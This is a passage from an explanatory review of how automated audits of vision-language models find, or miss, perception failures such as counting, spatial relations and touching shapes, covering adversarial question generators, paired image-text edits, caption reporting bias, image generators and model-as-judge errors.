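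The questioner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes several questions about the same COCO photograph and the same ability, and the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answers them. GPT-4o judges the answers, and a person takes over when GPT-4o's repeated verdicts disagree or its stated confidence is low. Training then makes the questioner favour wordings that led to wrong answers over those that did not. After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the questioner's questions had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%.

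FuzzingRL's questions also caused errors in models that weren't used in the training. GPT-4o answered 83.9% correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B 73.8%, while people got all of them right. However, a separate comparison in the paper lists GPT-4o's error rate on FuzzingRL's questions as 34.47%, which conflicts with the 83.9% accuracy and exactly matches the error rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Xu and colleagues describe four recurring patterns:

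- **Large counts:** Models usually counted small numbers of objects correctly, but accuracy fell sharply above five.
- **Point of view:** Changing "closer to you" to "closer to the camera" could change the answer.
- **Yes-or-no questions:** Models tended to answer Yes too often.
- **Added conditions:** Models often failed when a question asked how many cars there would be if 20 more arrived.

The first pattern is a counting failure much like those in BlindTest, although a photograph with more than five objects may also be more cluttered. The second involves position, but it shows that the model's answer depends on the wording, which can happen even if the image information reaches the model intact. Orientation was on the initial list of abilities but is not among the four patterns.

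### Changing an image without describing the change

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026) is a mixed case. It starts from existing pictures paired with questions, captions or statements that people wrote. An image network encodes each picture as a 32-by-32 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 8,192. Software then replaces the 15 most common codes in the grid with others and converts the result back into a picture. This can alter colours, shading and texture without anyone having to put the change into words. Other software rewrites the text.

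Each test in VLTest has four versions: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. VLTest reports a joint failure if the model is right on the first three and wrong on the last. In one example, the image edit shifted the shading on some donuts, and the new text asked "Which color do these donuts have?" instead of "What color are the donuts?" The model answered "brown" for the first three versions and "yellow" for the version with both changes.

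Llama-4-Maverick, a VLM from another family, checks that the right answer has stayed the same before judging the model's reply. Human labellers agreed with about 90% to 95% of the joint failures it confirmed in the samples they reviewed. The method found 112 to 250 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests on four general-purpose VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 180 joint failures from the other, task-specific models by type. They assigned 52 to matching attributes with the right things, 46 to spatial or other relations, 34 to quantities, counts and the scope of a statement, and 48 to word meanings, fine categories or parts. Of the 34 quantity failures, 26 came from one task, in which models judge statements about two photographs. The sample contained 60 failures from each of three tasks, so it does not show how common each type is in general.

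These failures differ from those in BlindTest because the model had answered the original question correctly. They show that its answers about position or number can be unstable, but not that it cannot perceive either property. Duan and colleagues also keep only changes that leave the right answer the same, so they cannot gradually separate two touching circles and record the gap at which the model's answer changes.

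### Low-level properties in the reported results

The 2022 and 2023 systems came before *Eyes Wide Shut?* and BlindTest, but none of them asked a VLM questions about images. The 2026 systems did, but only after both sets of failures were public. Jain and colleagues cite both as weaknesses that people had found by hand. The 2026 results can therefore show whether a method can find such failures, but not whether it would have found them before people did.

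In the table, a property counts as reported only if it appears among a system's failures, not just on a list of topics.

| System | Position or spatial relations | Count | Orientation | Touching, crossing or overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, with caption pairs (text only) | Reported | Reported | Mentioned under spatial relations | Not reported |
| Tong and colleagues, without caption pairs (text only) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
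| Gao and colleagues | Outside the rules | Outside the rules | Outside the rules | Outside the rules, though the detector missed partly covered objects |
| Wiles and colleagues | Not tested (object labels only) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Jain and colleagues | Reported, including adjacency | Reported | Not among the highlighted skills | Unclear ("intersection detection", "connector connectivity") |
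| Xu and colleagues | Reported, including which thing is closer | Reported, above five | On the topic list, but not among the patterns | Occlusion on the topic list, but not among the patterns |
| Duan and colleagues | Reported, 46 of 180 with other relations | Reported, 34 of 180 with quantifiers and scope | No separate type | No separate type |

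## Why audits that begin with words missed these failures

None of the audits described so far clearly reported that a model misjudges whether shapes touch, cross or overlap. Those from before 2024 reported almost no low-level failures in image models. To find such a failure, an auditor has to suspect it, describe it precisely enough to test, obtain images that trigger it, and judge the model's answers correctly. An audit can go wrong at any of these stages, though the evidence for this is much better for some stages than for others.

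### People rarely write down the obvious

*Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023), following Gordon and Van Durme, defines reporting bias as people's tendency to mention less than they know. For example, people write about murder more often than breathing because everyone knows that people breathe. Captions also leave out a great deal. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) used 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled everything they could see. On average, a photograph contained about eight main objects, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

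Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for four kinds of information that captions tend to omit: spatial relations, counts, negation and order in time. They searched for phrases such as "right of", then checked samples of 100 matches by hand, because many were irrelevant ("right of way"). In LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web images with their texts, about 0.1% of the texts described a visible spatial relation and 1.7% gave a count, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

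One possible explanation for why people leave position and number out of image descriptions comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. "A cat and a dog" is usually enough, and "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the arrangement matters. "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" and rarely adds useful information.

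A language model trained on such texts may reproduce this habit. GPT-4 generated part of LLaVA-1.5's training data, under instructions to discuss counts and relative positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the training texts, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% described a count visible in the image. Some texts were wrong about the image, for example saying "left of" for something on the right.

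If the same omissions also leave VLMs short of training examples, VLMs will tend to be weak at the things a language model seldom mentions. Kamath and colleagues tested part of this idea by training LLaVA-1.5-13B further on two sets of about 26,000 examples. It scored 54.4% on a counting test when 39% of the examples involved counting, and 50.7% when 6.9% did. The difference is about 19 of 507 questions, so it supports the idea only modestly.

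However, people can easily describe positions and counts when asked. In a controlled study, Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three of them from existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Order in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
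| COCO (no specific request) | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for counts and positions) | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo (asks for counts and positions) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| New instructions (ask for all four) | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

Asking for counts and positions produced more counts and positions but had no effect on order in time. The person giving the instructions therefore has to know what is missing. So in an audit, a language model could probably write good questions about crossing lines if asked, but may not raise the topic unprompted.

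The reporting-bias explanation is still an inference from captions. Someone listing the likely weaknesses of a vision system has a different purpose from someone captioning a photograph, and can draw on research papers that discuss such weaknesses. The closest thing to a direct test is the comparison by Tong and colleagues, in which GPT-4 named only two of 14 failure patterns without seeing example failures. The 12 it missed included all four kinds of information that Kamath and colleagues studied, but picking two of the 14 at random would also miss all four 49% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unaided language model overlooks real failures, but it barely supports reporting bias as the reason.

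A list of topics avoids relying on a language model to guess where a VLM will fail, but someone still has to choose the topics. Xu and colleagues chose their 24 abilities to match what researchers commonly test VLMs on, so a weakness was likely to be on the list only if people already knew to look for it. Given a topic, a language model could write difficult questions about it. Even before any training, their eight instructions about question style reduced a VLM's accuracy from 93.29% to 85.33%. Jain and colleagues used no list, and their questioner began testing some skills only late in training, after it had exploited the target's more basic weaknesses. Feedback from real errors can apparently lead a questioner to some weaknesses that a language model would not have guessed.

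### Naming a weakness and specifying an image

Some properties may be hard to put into words, even for someone who suspects a problem. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues write that the exact size and position of a shape on a white canvas is "typically not describable in natural language, even for humans". They were suggesting why VLMs might fail, not discussing audits.

*BabyVision* (Chen et al.) similarly attributes the models' failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". In this account, a VLM translates a picture into language before it reasons. The translation can preserve "a red car on a road", but it loses whatever language cannot express, such as the precise curve of an edge or the exact point where two lines meet.

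Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from the reasoning that models wrote when they failed. In one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to find the piece that fits a gap in a hexagonal pattern. It described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck", and chose the wrong one. A person would compare the outlines directly. They also point out that extra training, which mainly encourages longer written reasoning, did not help with tracking lines, the task they consider hardest to put into words.

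This evidence is suggestive, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A VLM's language model also receives the picture as lists of numbers, so visual information does not have to be put into words first. And if words were the main obstacle, models should do better when they can draw their answers. Chen and colleagues tested this on 280 of the puzzles by asking three image generators to mark the solution on the picture. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% overall and 6.7% of the tracking puzzles. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. These scores are not directly comparable with those of models that answer in text, but they are no evidence that drawing removes the difficulty.

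These categories of failure can be described in words. An auditor can easily write "Do the circles overlap?", and GPT-4 named the nine patterns in MMVP after reading the questions.

Specifying the images that cause the failure is harder. "Two separate circles" covers both images with a gap of half a diameter, which GPT-4o nearly always judged correctly, and images with a gap of a twentieth of a diameter, which it usually got wrong. "Two circles very close together" is better, but it could still include wider gaps that cause fewer errors. An auditor who tried only a few images fitting either description might see hardly any errors and drop the idea.

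A measurement such as "a gap of 0.05 diameters" is ordinary language, and it specifies the picture exactly. Audits that begin with words are therefore limited by loose description rather than by language itself. An auditor would still not know in advance which gap causes trouble, but a program can try a range of gaps, as BlindTest's did. No published experiment compares an audit that uses only verbal descriptions with one that can also use measurements, so this explanation remains an inference.

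### Image generators as test makers

An auditor who has a good description still needs a picture that matches it. One option is to use an image generator, but generators often get the crucial detail wrong.

*AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured this by turning each of the 300 MMVP questions into two prompts. The implicit prompt gives the general scene, such as "dog in grass", and the explicit prompt adds the detail the question is about, such as "dog in grass looking to the right". People graded the resulting images because the researchers did not trust VLMs to judge positions.

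On explicit prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 90.5% of the images right, DALL-E 3 got 77.3% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large got 60.6%. The table shows how often each generator got both images in a pair right, as an auditor would need for a test like MMVP. The last column shows the average pair accuracy of 11 VLMs, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on the original questions.

| Category | DALL-E 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 11 VLMs answering MMVP |
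|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 43% | 57% | 14% | 67% |
| Quantity and count | 50% | 67% | 25% | 56% |
| Position and relations | 56% | 81% | 13% | 52% |
| Orientation and direction | 40% | 93% | 20% | 57% |
| Colour and appearance | 86% | 93% | 64% | 75% |
| Average of all nine categories | 59% | 83% | 35% | 64% |

Image generators and VLMs both struggled with counting, so an audit that relies on generated images may lack good ones for testing that weakness. But across the nine categories, the generators' average scores correlate only weakly with the VLMs' (about 0.33), and some categories are small, with seven pairs for text and 12 for counting.

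A wrong image does more harm than a missing one. If the prompt asks for six apples, the generator draws seven, and the audit takes "six" as the correct answer, then a VLM that answers seven is marked wrong and one that answers six is marked right. A person can throw such images away, and a generator that succeeds on 40% of pairs should produce a usable pair after two or three attempts on average. Many details therefore only require more attempts and more checking, but repeated attempts may not help with others, since none of the three generators produced a picture of a keyboard with the Z key hidden. When Basappa and colleagues had GPT-5 reword 40 of the prompts, DALL-E 3 did no better.

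Newer generators still have similar problems. *DynEval* (2026) finds that they handle standard spatial relations well but that counting remains one of their hardest tasks. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the right number of objects, in the right places and facing the right way. GPT-Image-2 produced 68.2% of the layouts correctly when the prompt described them from the viewer's perspective, and 38.2% when it described the same layouts from the perspective of an object in the scene (for instance, to a person's own left).

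The obvious way around these failures is to have a language model write code that draws the image. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) compared this approach with image generators on 801 prompts made as hard as possible, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks that could be scored. GPT-6 Astra, writing code for a web page, did so in 40.5%. On prompts about quantity and precision, the gap was wider, at 17.1% against 40.8%.

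These prompts are far harder than two circles, which a few lines of code can draw from their centres and radii. The code also records the right answer. Code does not help with failures that depend on photographs, such as misjudging which way a real dog is facing, but an auditor did not need an image generator for most of BlindTest.

The limits of generators also explain little about the audits of image models described earlier, because only the one by Wiles and colleagues generated pictures from text. The others started from existing images, and none drew shapes with code. Photo collections rarely include two circles separated by a thin white gap, so the choice of image source may well have mattered, but nobody has rerun one of these audits with drawings to find out.

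### When the judge makes the same mistake

Many recent audits use a second VLM to decide whether the first one answered correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model answers 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions, so the second model misses one in five of the first model's failures. It also marks 16% of all answers as failures when they are correct. If both models are wrong on the same questions, they always agree, and the audit reports no failures.

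Models sometimes share errors. *Humanity's First Exam* has a question that 15 of 18 models failed, and *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes questions to which three separately trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. There were only 11 such questions across three benchmarks, too few to estimate how often this happens in an audit.

In *VL-RewardBench* (2024), models judging which of two answers was better made more mistakes about perception than about reasoning. Qwen2-VL-72B chose wrongly in 55.9% of the counting cases, which is worse than guessing, although the benchmark focuses on cases that are difficult for strong models.

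Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated two reasons for such mistakes. They took correct answers, changed only a visual detail such as a colour or a count, and checked whether the judge model preferred the original. They also asked the judge directly about the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. This included 14.0% in which it also misread the picture when asked directly, and 16.4% in which it read the picture correctly. For a model specially trained as a judge, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. For both models, more than half of the errors occurred when the model had read the picture correctly.

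Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that vision-language models acting as judges often prefer the more detailed answer even if it is false. In one example, one answer correctly says that the image does not show a park's name, and the other invents a name. The judge prefers the invented name, although the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues also tested six judges with and without the image. Removing the image never lowered a judge's accuracy by more than about 4 points, and on one benchmark two of the six did slightly better without it. The preference for detail should matter less in an audit with one-word answers, which leave little room for it.

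Newer judges can be much better, but they vary. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, gave nine judges a correct piece of reasoning and a copy with one false statement about the image. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the correct version higher 87% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ties count as failures, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judge was guessing. Khanbayov and Kurban also warn against tests that edit the image and check whether the judge's verdict changes, because a judge may miss an edit that is too subtle. On one dataset, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every false statement but scored zero on the editing test.

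Better procedures reduce the problem. When Hu and colleagues asked a VLM directly about 117 difficult details in generated images, it agreed with people on 68.4%. When the VLM first had to mark the relevant objects on the image, and a program did the counting and measuring, agreement rose to 91.5%. *VRIQ* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 decisions about whether a model had described a puzzle correctly, though the researchers had reference descriptions of the puzzles. With an answer key, the judge may not need the image. In *BabyVision*, a language model compared each answer with the key and agreed with human graders every time.

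The earliest audits didn't use VLM judges, so mistakes in judging cannot explain why they missed low-level failures. Such mistakes are a more serious concern for the 2026 audits, which used VLMs as judges, because a judge may make the same mistake as the target model. But those audits still found counting and position errors, and none of them measured how often the judge and the target made the same mistake.

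### Benchmarks that did not require a close look

High benchmark scores also gave auditors little reason to suspect a problem. MMMU, a popular benchmark, has 11,500 college-level questions with images. Chen and colleagues, who built the MMStar benchmark in 2024, found that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the images. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues use the same figure for the share of questions that do not need the image. That is a stronger claim, because some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. If every question had four options, a model that knew 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 43%.

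Models can do well even on benchmarks that require the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, which asks about charts, and 94.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, but it counted the crossings of two lines correctly only 75% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models recognise the overall trend of a line without picking out details such as where it meets another. They also note that GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but scored lower on BlindTest. An auditor who used these scores to decide what to test would probably not have suspected a problem with crossing lines or started there, though nothing about the benchmarks would have prevented the test.

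### Two circles, 4.8 pixels apart

An audit could have missed the narrowest gap in BlindTest at every stage. That gap is 4.8 pixels, between the largest circles on the smallest canvas. The table shows how each stage of a hypothetical audit of GPT-4o could miss it.

| Stage | How the audit could miss the failure | What would prevent this | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Nobody suspects that GPT-4o takes a gap for contact | Examples of earlier errors | An experiment with GPT-4, on text only, which does not explain the omissions |
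| Expression | "Two circles close together" also fits gaps that cause few errors | A measurement | None |
| Images | The photo collection has no such picture, or the generator joins the circles | Drawing code | Generators' error rates for counts and positions, but not for gaps |
| Judging | The judge also takes the gap for contact | The distance recorded by the drawing program | Judges' error rates, but not how often they share the target's errors |

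BlindTest's results allow a rough estimate of the risk in the last row. At this relative gap, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82%. If their errors were independent of GPT-4o's, Claude 3 Sonnet would accept about two thirds of GPT-4o's wrong answers as correct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a fifth. A second copy of GPT-4o would probably accept nearly all of them. A short drawing script would have removed the problems at the last three stages, so the first stage, where the auditor has to think of trying the test, matters most in this case.

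### Timing and aim

A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone had looked. None of the audits from 2022 and 2023 asked a VLM questions about images. GPT-4V became widely available only in the autumn of 2023, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* appeared in January 2024, so auditors had a few months to find the failures first.

The early audits of image models also had other aims, and their definitions of failure excluded most low-level errors, however well the auditors chose their words. None of the published audits lists the suspicions that auditors tested and dropped, so someone may have tested crossing lines on a few easy images, seen no errors and stopped without reporting it.

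People who started from words had found some of these weaknesses before 2024. Kamath and colleagues cite work from 2023 on the poor counting and spatial reasoning of vision-language models, including the study behind the What'sUp photographs. The claim that language-first methods missed low-level failures is therefore too broad. It is more plausible for touching, crossing and overlap than for counting and position.

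The dates and rules are documented, but they cannot establish what an audit of VLMs would have found in 2023. They also don't fully explain why audits missed these failures in 2026, when auditors had suitable models and could read about the failures. Orientation and occlusion were on the list that Xu and colleagues used, but neither was among their main findings. Their target model may have performed well on both, or the COCO photographs may have been too easy.

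Researchers could still test the rival explanations using old open models. They could ask a language model from mid-2023, trained before any of these papers appeared, to look for weaknesses in LLaVA-1.5. They would run the audit once with only photographs, once with a drawing program as well, and once starting from a few examples of real errors. If the audit with only photographs found the failures, lack of time and interest would be the best explanation for why nobody had reported them. If only the audit with the drawing program found them, the images were the obstacle. If only the audit with examples did, the language model had lacked the right hypotheses.
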